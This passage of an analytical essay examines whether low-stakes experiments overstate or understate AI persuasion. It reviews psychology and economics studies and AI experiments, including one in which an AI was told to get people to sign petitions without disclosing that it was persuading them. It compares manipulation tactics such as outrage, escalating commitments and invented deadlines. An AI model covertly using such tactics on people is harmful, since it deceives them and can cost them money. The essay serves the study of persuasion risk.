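Real donations, such as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, test more directly whether an AI wins more than the agreement people give when it costs them nothing. If Camerer and Hogarth's observation about small payments applies to persuasion, most of the overstatement should disappear when a £3 donation replaces a free slider, and raising the donation from £3 to £300 should remove much less. However, a donation screens out only those people for whom agreeing is worth less than the amount requested. Somebody who would give £3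 to avoid seeming mean will still agree out of politeness in a £3 experiment, but would probably refuse at amounts well below £300.

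## The case that low-stakes tests understate persuasion

Raising the stakes can also make people easier to persuade. Imagine a man who gets a letter saying he owes £4,000 in tax, due by Friday. He is frightened, has little time and doesn't understand the rules, so he asks a chatbot what to do. If it tells him a certain firm can settle the debt for £900, he will badly want that to be true. A participant paid to chat about tax policy for fifteen minutes feels no such fear or hope, and doesn't need the AI's help.

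If people like this man are easier to persuade, a low score in the laboratory should not reassure us. An AI that barely changes participants' ratings on a slider might still talk him into paying the £900.

People who discuss AI seem mostly to imply that low-stakes tests understate persuasion. Google DeepMind defines its threshold for manipulation in terms of high-stakes contexts, but persuasion would do more harm in those contexts even if people were no easier to persuade. The evidence that people might be easier to persuade when the stakes are high comes from older work in psychology and economics that didn't involve AI.

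### When the outcome affects the listener

Psychologists use the word involvement for how much an issue matters to someone personally. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested how it affects persuasion in 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recorded speech in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The researchers told half of them that the change was being considered for the following year, and the other half that it would come in ten years, long after they had left. The policy review was a cover story, so even the first group had no real stake.

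The speech came in two versions. The strong one offered statistics and other evidence, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had brought in the exam. The weak one relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the speech to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

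The table shows how much more the students agreed with the proposal than 18 others who heard no speech. The units are roughly standard deviations, and a minus sign means they agreed less.

| Speech | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert commission | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| Strong arguments, school class | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Weak arguments, expert commission | −0.20 | +0.43 |
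| Weak arguments, school class | −0.40 | −0.46 |

The students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments when the exam might affect them, and mainly to who had written the speech when the exam was ten years away. Those who might be affected had a selfish reason to oppose the exam, since it would have made their lives harder, but the strong arguments still persuaded them.

A researcher who tested strong arguments from the school class using only the distant exam would have found almost no persuasion (0.06) and missed a large effect on students with something to lose (0.79). But with weak arguments from the expert commission, the same low-stakes test would have found an effect of 0.43 that disappeared when the exam was close. The comparison group was small, and the researchers surveyed it about two years later, so the differences between the speeches are more reliable than the differences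 between each speech and the comparison group.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern in advertising. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, they showed students a magazine advertisement endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students with high involvement in the product, and the endorser mattered more to those with low involvement.

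### Which stakes, and whose experiments

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined the results of 38 studies and found that the effect of involvement depends on what people have at stake. In some studies, the issue affected an outcome that participants cared about, such as getting a degree. In others, participants expected to discuss their opinion with someone who might judge them, or the issue was tied to their values. The table shows the difference in persuasion between people with high and low involvement, in standard deviations.

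| What was at stake | All studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal outcome | +0.02 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| The impression made on others | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Personal values | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Only the first row supports the idea that low-stakes tests understate persuasion, and only for strong arguments. When weak arguments are included, the average effect of a personal outcome is close to zero. People whose values were at stake were harder to persuade even with strong arguments, which matters because many AI persuasion experiments are about politics. The row on impressions, which is the closest to a risk to reputation, is based on only five studies, but it suggests that people who expect others to judge their opinion are, if anything, slightly harder to persuade. The case for understatement therefore applies mainly to money, health and safety.

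Even there, the size of the effect depends on who ran the experiment. Johnson and Eagly separated the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues, and one by another researcher trained at Ohio State University, from everyone else's. In the Ohio State group's studies, a personal stake raised persuasion by 0.56 with strong arguments and lowered it by 0.58 with weak ones. In the other studies, the figures were +0.14 and +0.01, neither clearly different from zero. Johnson and Eagly couldn't explain the gap, but suggested that the Ohio State group might have made the issue feel more important to participants or might have been less likely to publish weak results.

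The studies also covered a narrow range of topics, so they provide little evidence about persuasion when someone's life savings are at stake. Of the 20 studies with a personal outcome at stake, 16 were about university issues, and 11 of those used the same proposal for a comprehensive exam.

The word "strong" is also a problem. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) relays the objection that this makes strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones by definition. Arguments chosen this way also need not be sound. A lie supported by invented statistics could pass the same test, and the students in Missouri, who listened through headphones in separate cubicles, had no way to check the figures they heard.

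Careful listening protects people from bad arguments only if they can recognise them. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, reports two experiments in which a personal stake made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments only when they knew little about the topic. If a well-made lie works like a strong argument, people with a lot to lose and little knowledge of the subject may be especially vulnerable to it.

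### When people can't judge for themselves

The Missouri results count against one part of the case, that people with something to lose depend on whoever seems knowledgeable. The expert commission's authority mattered less when the exam was near. But any student can follow an argument about exams. Petty and colleagues expected people to fall back on cues such as expertise when they lacked the motivation or the ability to think an argument through. The man with the tax bill has the motivation, but fear, a deadline and unfamiliar rules may leave him unable to think the argument through.

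*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) tested conformity when people want to be right but can't see the answer clearly. It adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. According to Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016), each participant saw a photo of one person and then tried to pick that person out of a line-up of four. Two other students, secretly working for the researchers, answered first and both gave the same wrong answer on 26 trials.

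The researchers told some participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told others that it was only a pilot study. In the easy version, participants saw the photo for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw the photo for half a second and the line-up for one second.

Participants who thought the answer mattered were less likely to repeat the others' mistake on the easy task but more likely to repeat it on the hard task. Baron and colleagues found the hard-task result in both of their studies. Open Textbooks attributes the difference to people's reasons for following others. When the answer is obvious, people go along mostly to fit in, and they stop when accuracy matters. When they are unsure, they treat other people's answers as information, which they want more when accuracy matters.

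The participants were sensible to trust the other two, since two people who agree are usually better evidence than a half-second glimpse. They were misled only because the two were working together. The man with the tax bill is in much the same position. If he can't judge the advice himself, caring more about getting it right gives him more reason to rely on a source that seems knowledgeable, even if it is wrong. A test in which he had nothing to lose would miss this added reliance.

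That experiment differs a lot from his situation, though. The participants offered a chance of $20 were also given a speech about the importance of the task, so the money alone may not have caused the difference. Nobody tried to persuade the participants with arguments, and they had no obvious reason to suspect the other two. They also had to pick someone from the line-up, whereas a person who isn't sure about an investment can leave the money where it is.

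### A month's income and the appeal of certainty

A persuader can also exploit people's wish to be safe, which may grow with the amount of money involved. The evidence comes from the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Under this theory, a person assigns a value (u) to each possible outcome, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

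The French economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in 1953. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, used this version of it for their high-stakes test:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 shillings for certain | 89% chance of 10,000, 10% chance of 50,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of 10,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 50,000, otherwise nothing |

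If getting nothing has a value of zero, the theory recommends the safer option in the first choice when

u(10,000) > 0.89 × u(10,000) + 0.10 × u(50,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(10,000) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(10,000) > 0.10 × u(50,000)

This is also the condition for taking the safer option in the second choice, so someone who follows the theory should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Many people instead take the certain money in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Allais thought large sums would make this pattern more common, because certainty would then matter more.

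Gneezy and colleagues tested his prediction with 955 students in Nairobi. Some faced prizes of 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, and others faced the amounts in the table, 10,000 and 50,000 shillings. The 10,000 shillings (about $80) equalled the median participant's monthly income. Students playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so the researchers compared those who made the first choice with those who made the second. If everyone followed the theory, the same share of students would take the safer option in both choices.

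| Prizes | Safer option, first choice | Safer option, second choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 15% | 5% | 10 pp |
| Large, real | 56% | 32% | 24 pp |
| Small, hypothetical | 28% | 11% | 17 pp |
| Large, hypothetical | 48% | 17% | 31 pp |

When the money was real, the gap grew from 10 points with small prizes to 24 points with large ones. Students didn't rush the decision when more was at stake. Their median time was 137 seconds with large real prizes and 118 seconds with small ones. Large bonuses did no clear harm to people's answers in the study by Enke and colleagues, which used the same laboratory, but here large sums moved people further from the standard theory.

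It is debatable whether that is a mistake, since the researchers treat these choices as preferences with no objectively correct answer. But a persuader could exploit the pattern either way. If certainty appeals more when the sums are large, a false promise of a guaranteed return may work better on someone with £30,000 to invest than on a participant with £1. An openly risky scheme would probably do worse, because the students also became much more cautious. However, the experiment had no persuader, and the students could gain money but not lose any of their own.

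In both choices, students facing large imaginary prizes behaved more like those facing large real prizes than students facing small real prizes did. Researchers who can't afford large prizes in persuasion experiments may therefore predict how people would act with a real £1,000 at stake better by using an imaginary £1,000 than a real £1. In the valuation studies, by contrast, people overstated more as the amounts grew, but choosing between gambles offers less opportunity to look generous or please a researcher.

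The match was imperfect. People underestimated their own caution in the second choice, where only 17% took the safer option when the large prizes were imaginary, compared with 32% when they were real. The researchers also couldn't show statistically that the 31-point gap was closer than the 10-point gap to the real gap of 24 points. They recommend that anyone who can't afford large real stakes pilot both small real stakes and large hypothetical ones, and investigate if the results differ.

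### Checking, waiting and asking for advice

People with a lot to lose can wait or seek advice, but these experiments made that difficult. The students in Missouri had only the speech, and Baron's participants had to answer on the spot. The students in Nairobi took part online and had up to an hour, so they could perhaps have asked someone. But most of those with a month's income at stake decided within two and a half minutes, which left little time to get advice.

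Johnson and Eagly suggest that involved people who hear weak arguments may wait for better information or look for it themselves. If so, experiments like these exaggerate the danger.

Checking helps more against crude lies than against skilful misdirection, and a simple model shows how this could tip the result either way. Let m be the share of people whom a false claim would persuade if nobody checked, c the share of those people who check it, and d the chance that a check reveals the truth. The share who end up persuaded is

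m × (1 − c × d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m is 10% in a test with no money at stake, where nobody checks the claim. With real money at stake, fear and hope raise m to 15%, but half of those people now check. If the lie is that a firm has a licence, checking might expose it 90% of the time, so the share persuaded would fall to about 8%. If the lie is about how a fund will perform in a recession, checking might expose it only 10% of the time, so the share would be about 14%. The test would therefore overstate persuasion for the licence claim and understate it for the fund claim.

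A persuader can also try to keep people from checking properly, by inventing a deadline or offering a reference who is part of the fraud. Asking the same chatbot again is hardly a check on its advice. In an emergency or a long-running scam, people may have little chance to check, even when they have a lot to lose.

The views about low-stakes tests make different predictions for a false claim when the stakes rise:

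| View of low-stakes tests | Claim that is easy to check | Claim that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| They carry over | About the same persuasion | About the same persuasion |
| They overstate persuasion | Much less, because people look it up | Less, because people who are unsure refuse |
| They understate persuasion | Less, if people have time to check | More, because people who are unsure rely on the persuader |

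An experiment with easy claims would do little to settle the argument between the last two views, since both predict that persuasion will fall. They differ on what people do when a claim is hard and they can't tell whether the persuader is right. This probably depends on whether doing nothing feels safe. A woman who doubts a chatbot's investment advice can keep her savings in the bank. The man with the tax bill thinks something bad will happen on Friday if he does nothing, so being unsure may make him more willing to do as he is told.

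## Does a stake change the effect of persuasion or only the average choice?

Even if people give the same average amount to charity whether the money is imaginary or real, an AI persuader might still increase imaginary donations more than real ones. Fitzgerald makes this argument in detail in a January 2026 article in *Experimental Economics*. The argument undermines the use of null results on patience and risk to defend experiments with hypothetical stakes. It equally undermines the use of valuation studies, in which people overstated what they would pay, to claim that such experiments overstate persuasion.

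### Levels and effects

Fitzgerald distinguishes elicitation experiments from intervention experiments. An elicitation experiment measures a level, such as the average price people would pay for a food product. An intervention experiment changes something for some participants and measures the effect, such as how much more people would pay if the product had a sustainability label. Persuasion experiments are intervention experiments, with the persuader in place of the label.

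Most studies of hypothetical choices, however, only look at levels. They assign people at random to real or imaginary money and compare the average choices:

bias in the average = average(hypothetical) − average(real)

To find the bias in the effect, a researcher has to vary the persuader as well as the stake, which takes four groups:

bias in the effect = [average(AI, hypothetical) − average(control, hypothetical)] − [average(AI, real) − average(control, real)]

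The first bracket is the persuasion effect without a stake, and the second is the effect with one. If the effect is positive, a positive bias means the hypothetical test overstates persuasion.

In this invented example, people decide whether to put money into a fund:

| Stakes | Control group says yes | AI group says yes | Average | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 pp |
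| Real | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 pp |

The average is unbiased, but the effect is biased by 20 percentage points. This could happen if people with imaginary money gave the fund little thought and mostly followed the AI's suggestion, while people with real money looked into the fund themselves and ignored the AI. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that stakes make no difference.

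A hypothetical test can also overstate the average choice but measure the persuasion effect correctly. Suppose 60% of the control group and 80% of the AI group say yes to a hypothetical investment, but 30% and 50% say yes to a real one. The hypothetical test overstates agreement by 30 points in both groups, so the persuasion effect is 20 points with or without a real stake.

Fitzgerald shows why with a standard regression equation:

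Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Here Y is the outcome, D is 1 for people who meet the AI and 0 for the control group, and S is 1 for hypothetical stakes and 0 for real ones. The persuasion effect is β₁ with real stakes and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical stakes, so the bias in the effect is β₃. If a share p of the participants meet the AI, the bias in the average choice is β₂ + pβ₃. In the investment example, β₂ is −10, β₃ is 20 and p is one half, so the bias in the average choice is zero.

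The two parts can't be worked out from their sum alone. A study with no persuader, like those on patience and risk, can only measure β₂. In the investment example, such a study would show that people say yes 10 points less often when the money is imaginary. Tests with hypothetical stakes overstate persuasion by 20 points in that example, but a reader who saw only the 10-point drop might expect them to understate it.

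This algebra shows that averages can mislead, but not how often they do. If people approach real and hypothetical choices in the same way, both biases will be zero, so finding no difference in the average choice is still weak evidence that the effect of persuasion carries over. Measuring how much the two biases differ in practice requires experiments with all four groups.

### What happened in experiments with all four groups

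Fitzgerald reanalysed three such experiments. In the first, by Ceccato and colleagues, people split €5 with a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, so that they had to give some away, or in the stranger's, so that they had to take some out. In the second, the yogurt experiment by Fang and colleagues, some people shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket and others chose from pictures or labels. The third was the anchoring test by Enke and colleagues, from which Fitzgerald left out the students who could win a month's income.

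The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval) extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Experiment | Intervention | Data | Bias in the average | Bias in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting €5 | Giving instead of taking | 348 people | +9.3 pp (2.6) | −9.5 pp (5.2) |
| Buying yogurt | Virtual-reality shop | 1,024 choices | +18.2 pp (4.0) | +4.9 pp (8.0) |
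| Estimating a quantity | Anchor one point higher | 626 answers | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 points (0.07) |

In the first experiment, imaginary money made people appear more generous, but the estimated effect of giving instead of taking shifted in the opposite direction. Someone who knew only the bias in the average would have guessed the wrong direction for the bias in the effect. But the estimate of that shift is imprecise, and its confidence interval just includes zero.

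The yogurt experiment is the most relevant to polite agreement. Hypothetical stakes raised the share of people who chose a yogurt by 18 points, but raised the measured effect of virtual reality by only about 5 points, because the inflated answers appeared in both groups. This resembles the way a control group would cancel out polite agreement. But the true bias in the effect could be anywhere from about −11 to +21 points, so the experiment can't show that the cancellation was complete.

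Fitzgerald points out that the two biases in the anchoring test have different units. The bias in the effect is measured per point of the anchor. When the anchor rises from 20 to 80, that bias adds up to about 1 point, compared with an anchoring effect of about 30 points.

All three experiments had a clear bias in the average choice, and none had a bias in the effect that was significant at the usual 5% level. They support Fitzgerald's warning against inferring one from the other, but they don't show that real stakes usually change effects. They also aren't a representative sample. Fitzgerald had planned a much larger reanalysis, but a trial search found too few studies with public data. He included the anchoring study because one of its authors had taught him.

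A vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024), which Fitzgerald cites, provides stronger evidence that effects can differ. People's stated intentions predicted fairly well who got vaccinated, but not how donation-based incentives would affect vaccination. The incentives significantly reduced stated willingness to get vaccinated and significantly increased actual vaccination.

*Money Talks*, a research poster by Fitzgerald, gives another example. In data from Holt and Laury (2005), average caution did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical payment, but whether people became more cautious as the sums grew depended on whether the payment was real. That isn't surprising, since the intervention was a change in the amount of money, which matters more when the money is real.

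The poster therefore predicts that hypothetical stakes shrink the effects of interventions that change what people stand to gain or lose, and inflate the effects of interventions that don't. An AI that argues for a petrol tax doesn't change anyone's payoff, so a test with hypothetical stakes should overstate its effect. An AI that promises a guaranteed return changes what the target expects to gain, so such a test might understate its effect. If the prediction is right, the second and third views could both be correct, about different kinds of persuasion.

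The evidence for this prediction is thin so far. The poster cites experiments on whether people take more risks when using a foreign language, where effects were 53% smaller in studies with real incentives. But researchers who pay participants may differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, economists are more likely to pay, and they often recruit economics students, who may respond differently from psychology students. Fitzgerald himself raises this objection to a 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, which found that anchoring worked about equally well in paid and unpaid studies.

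The same mathematics applies to comparisons between groups. In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 Americans tests of competitiveness, honesty and reasoning, with real incentives for 2,000 of them. They compared men with women, rich with poor, graduates with non-graduates, and old with young. In 6 of the 12 comparisons, the unpaid data would have led to a different conclusion. This suggests that stakes affect some people more than others, so a persuasion effect could carry over from hypothetical to real stakes for some groups and not for others. But if those conclusions depended on statistical significance, the difference between the paid and unpaid results may be exaggerated, because a gap of the same size is easier to detect among 2,000 people than among 1,000.

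### Percentage points or odds

The answer can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio, because a cost lowers the share of people who would say yes without the AI. Suppose half of the control group say yes when it is free, but only 5% do when it costs £300. An AI that multiplies the odds of a yes by 2.33 in both cases would raise the first share by 20 percentage points, to 70%, but the second by only about 6 points, to 11%.

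| Cost of saying yes | Control group | AI group | Effect in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 20 | 2.33 |
| £300 | 5% | 11% | 6 | 2.33 |

Studying the same people, one researcher could report that the stake reduced persuasion by more than two-thirds, measured in percentage points, and another that it left persuasion unchanged, measured as an odds ratio. For the effect to stay at 20 percentage points, the AI would have to raise the share from 5% to 25%, an odds ratio of 6.3.

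One possible explanation is that everyone leans towards yes to some degree, and says yes if that leaning outweighs the cost. The AI might push everyone equally far, but many people are close to agreeing when saying yes is free and few are when it costs £300, so the same push changes more answers when it is free. The odds ratio then describes the strength of the push, and the difference in percentage points describes how many people change their answer.

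The number of people persuaded is more useful for estimating harm. In a population of 10,000, the AI would win 2,000 extra agreements when agreeing is free but only about 600 when it costs £300, although each of those 600 people would lose real money. To apply an odds ratio from a manipulation test with no money at stake to a choice that costs money, Google DeepMind would also need to know how many people would make that choice without the AI.

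Changing the units can't explain every difference. In the investment example, the AI had no effect with real money, and this would be true in either unit. In the vaccination example, the effect changed direction, as it would in either unit.

### Why direct tests are rare

Measuring the bias in an effect takes far more people than measuring the effect itself. Suppose N people are split equally among the four groups, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average outcome of n people then has a variance (the square of its standard error) of σ²/n.

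To estimate the persuasion effect across both kinds of stakes, the researcher compares the half of the participants who met the AI with the half who didn't:

variance of the effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The bias in the effect combines the averages of four groups, each with only a quarter of the participants:

variance of the bias = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The standard errors are the square roots, 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the bias. Halving a standard error takes 4 times as many people, so detecting a bias as large as the average effect takes 4 times the sample needed to detect the effect itself, and detecting a bias half as large takes 16 times.

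If an opinion scale has a standard deviation of 25 points and the average persuasion effect is 5 points, a study needs 784 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation uses the rule that the standard error can be no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. The next table shows how many people a study needs to detect a difference between the effects with and without real stakes.

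| Real stakes reduce the effect by | Effect without and with stakes | Bias ÷ average effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 and 0 | 2 | 784 |
| Two-thirds | 7.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 3,136 |
| Half | 6.7 and 3.3 | 0.67 | 7,056 |
| Two-fifths | 6.25 and 3.75 | 0.5 | 12,544 |
| A quarter | 5.7 and 4.3 | 0.29 | 38,416 |

A study of ordinary size can show whether persuasion disappears completely when money is at stake. Detecting a two-fifths drop would take 12,544 participants, more than the 10,101 in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. If half of the 12,544 each had £30 at stake, the stakes alone would cost about £188,000.

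In the yogurt experiment, Fitzgerald found that choices varied less and the effect could be measured more precisely when the stakes were hypothetical than when they were real. Economists often expect the opposite, that real stakes will make choices less erratic and so reduce the sample needed.

Researchers also have little reason to run these tests. Fitzgerald suspects that many have estimated how much hypothetical stakes bias an effect, found nothing significant and left the result out of their papers. When researchers do add incentives, they often do so for another purpose. In the review by Kaur and colleagues, 36 of the 97 papers on decisions made with AI mentioned using incentives for some purpose, largely to make the experiment more like real life.

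### The closest tests with AI

No published experiment appears to have randomised both whether people meet an AI persuader and whether their choices have real or hypothetical consequences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) came closest in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a set of studies of wrong AI advice. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, so trusting it was a mistake.

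Three of their studies had all four groups, with 812, 843 and 853 participants. In each study, half of the participants had access to the AI's answers. A separately chosen half gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no change if they declined to answer. For the others, answers did not affect pay. Participants with access could choose whether to see the AI's answer in Studies 2 and 3, but saw it automatically in Study 4.

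| Outcome | Study | No AI, no stake | No AI, stake | AI, no stake | AI, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined to answer | 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer | 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly | 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Answered correctly | 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answered correctly | 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

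The AI nearly stopped people from admitting that they didn't know, with or without money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people admit this more often, but less so if they had the AI. In none of their three studies did the effect of stakes differ significantly between people with and without the AI. The average difference, weighted by the precision of each study's estimate, was about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The AI's effect ranged from 16 to 33 points, so on this measure a test without stakes would have given about the same estimate of it.

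Measured in odds rather than percentage points, the AI's effect in Study 3 was smaller when money was at stake. The AI divided the odds of declining by about 23 when nothing was at stake, but by only about 8 when money was. Money raised the share of people with the AI who declined from 2% to 8%, which is four times as many but only 6 percentage points more.

The results for correct answers provide some support for the second view, that tests without stakes overstate persuasion. The AI reduced correct answers by about 17 points without money at stake and 11 with it in Study 3, and by about 20 and 13 points in Study 4. A stake of ten cents a question therefore shrank the AI's effect by roughly a third, and the difference was statistically significant in both studies. The difference was much smaller and not significant in Study 2, perhaps because participants saw the payments explained only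 once, rather than with every question as in the later studies.

In Study 3, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. Consulting it less can't fully explain the benefit, which persisted in Study 4, where people couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer. They must have overruled it more often. Some may have looked up the film, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people checked other sources. They also hadn't planned the analysis of correct answers in advance, so it needs repeating.

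It is hard to generalise from these studies to persuasion. The AI gave a brief answer and did not argue for it or respond to doubts. Nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents, and the topic, the colour of a cartoon turtle, is one few people feel strongly about.

Two other experiments varied the stake but gave everyone an AI's help, with opposite results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offered people a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each difficult maze they solved correctly. People relied less on wrong AI predictions when the bonus was larger.

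Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Some read that the disease was life-threatening, and they could earn a £4.50 bonus, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%. Others read that it was mild, and they could earn £1.50 with a more lenient accuracy target. Those with more at stake took longer but followed wrong AI advice more often.

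The difference may arise because people can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but can't easily check a diagnosis. That would fit the eyewitness experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which people who cared more about being right copied others more when the task was hard. But Johnson's study had only 52 participants, and it changed the money, the accuracy target and the story at once. The stake was also only apparent, since everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

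*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI persuader with stakes of different sizes. It randomly assigned 8,000 British adults to a persuasive or neutral chat, and to a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 that they could donate. The persuasive chat raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall. Among people with £2 or £4, it raised them by 12p, or about 4% of their average bonus. This gives little sign that persuasion collapses as the amount grows, but the researchers varied the bonus to make their results more general, not to test the effect of stakes. Nobody made a hypothetical donation for comparison. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also lacked a hypothetical comparison. It compared advice from an AI, advice from a person and no advice, but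 gave every decision-maker a chance at the same real £97.

### An experiment that could decide it

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to a persuasive AI or a neutral chat, and to a real or imaginary £300. If the AI had a large effect on a yes-or-no choice, the experiment would need fewer people than the opinion-scale example suggests. If that effect averaged 20 percentage points across real and imaginary stakes, about 1,760 people would give an 80% chance of detecting that it was half as large with real stakes. The prizes would cost about £26,000 if the researchers told people with real stakes in advance that one in ten of them would have their choices paid out. Fitzgerald supports this kind of lottery as a compromise, though he notes that most studies of it have also measured only average choices.

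If the AI raised agreement by 27 points with an imaginary £300 and by 13 with a real £300, the hypothetical test would have overstated persuasion. If the figures were reversed, the test would have understated it. If the effect was 20 points both times, the experiment would rule out a real stake halving the effect, but not reducing it by a quarter. The researchers would need to report the share of people who agreed in each of the four conditions, so that readers could check whether the result held in odds as well as percentage points. They would also need to run the experiment at least twice, once with an AI asking for a donation and once with an AI promising a return, because a real stake could weaken one appeal and strengthen the other.

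## Do changes of opinion predict action?

Most AI persuasion experiments measure opinions, but what people do matters more than how they rate a policy. An experiment with £300 at stake would test whether AI can still persuade people who have a lot of money to lose. A simpler test is whether an AI that changes people's opinions also gets them to do something easy, such as sign a petition. If it doesn't, its effect on opinion ratings is a poor guide to how it could affect what people do with their savings.

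The largest test so far is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the study that varied the size of a donation bonus. It reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Study 1 had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and Study 2 had 9,950 in March 2026, so about 3,200 people took part in both.

### Real petitions after a chat with an AI

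Each experiment used eight political issues, including facial recognition, tree protection and the treatment of mother pigs. Every issue had a real petition run by a campaigning organisation. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales before and after chatting with an AI. The petition then opened in a window, and people who wanted to sign entered their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. Signing was therefore slightly more serious than in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, where the petition was anonymous.

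In both experiments, about a fifth of the participants were in a control group and chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The rest chatted with an AI that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

Study 1 measured several other actions as well.

| Outcome in Study 1 | What participants did | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Rated the petition and the organisation | Nothing |
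| Signature | Gave a name and email address | A minute and some privacy |
| Donation | Gave away part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Up to £4 |
| Effort | Clicked repeatedly to raise 3p a click for the organisation, up to £3 | Time and boredom |
| Redirecting money | Chose whether to send the money raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, instead | Nothing |

In Study 2, the main outcome was signing, and participants also chose whether 25p should go to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

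The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in Study 1 and 19.7 in Study 2. In Study 1, it also raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 4.9 points. Study 2's new persuasion strategies can't fully explain its larger effect on signing, because even its weakest strategy, which supplied facts much as Study 1 had done, raised signing by 16.2 points. Newer models or more popular causes may have contributed to the difference.

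### The best way to change opinions was the worst way to get signatures

Study 2 compared eight strategies for the AI. It could give people facts and expert findings about the issue, explain what a single person's action could achieve, stir up sympathy and outrage, help people plan when and how to act, or tell them that they were the kind of person who acts on their values. It could also lead people from small promises to larger ones, get them to imagine regretting having done nothing, or combine any of these strategies.

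Facts about the issue changed opinions most, by 0.25 standard deviations, but raised signing least. The combined strategy raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Some strategies had no statistically significant effect on opinions, and one moved them by only 0.02 standard deviations, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points. A researcher who had measured only opinions would have thought that some of these strategies didn't work.

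Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each condition's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rise together perfectly, and 0 that neither predicts the other. It was 0.05 across 15 conditions in Study 1 and 0.18 across the eight strategies in Study 2. They had not planned this analysis before Study 1 but preregistered it for Study 2. They conclude that results based on opinions may be seriously misleading about behaviour.

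### How much 15 or eight conditions can show

These correlations come from thousands of people but very few conditions, and the number of conditions limits how precisely anyone can estimate them. The table gives the range of true correlations that each result allows at 95% confidence, using a standard approximation. The last column turns the correlation (r) into a prediction. If two conditions differ in their effect on opinion, the chance that the one with the larger effect also gets more signatures is

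1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

provided that both kinds of effect roughly follow a bell curve.

| | Conditions | Correlation | Plausible range | Chance of the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 52% (34% to 68%) |
| Study 2 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 56% (29% to 79%) |

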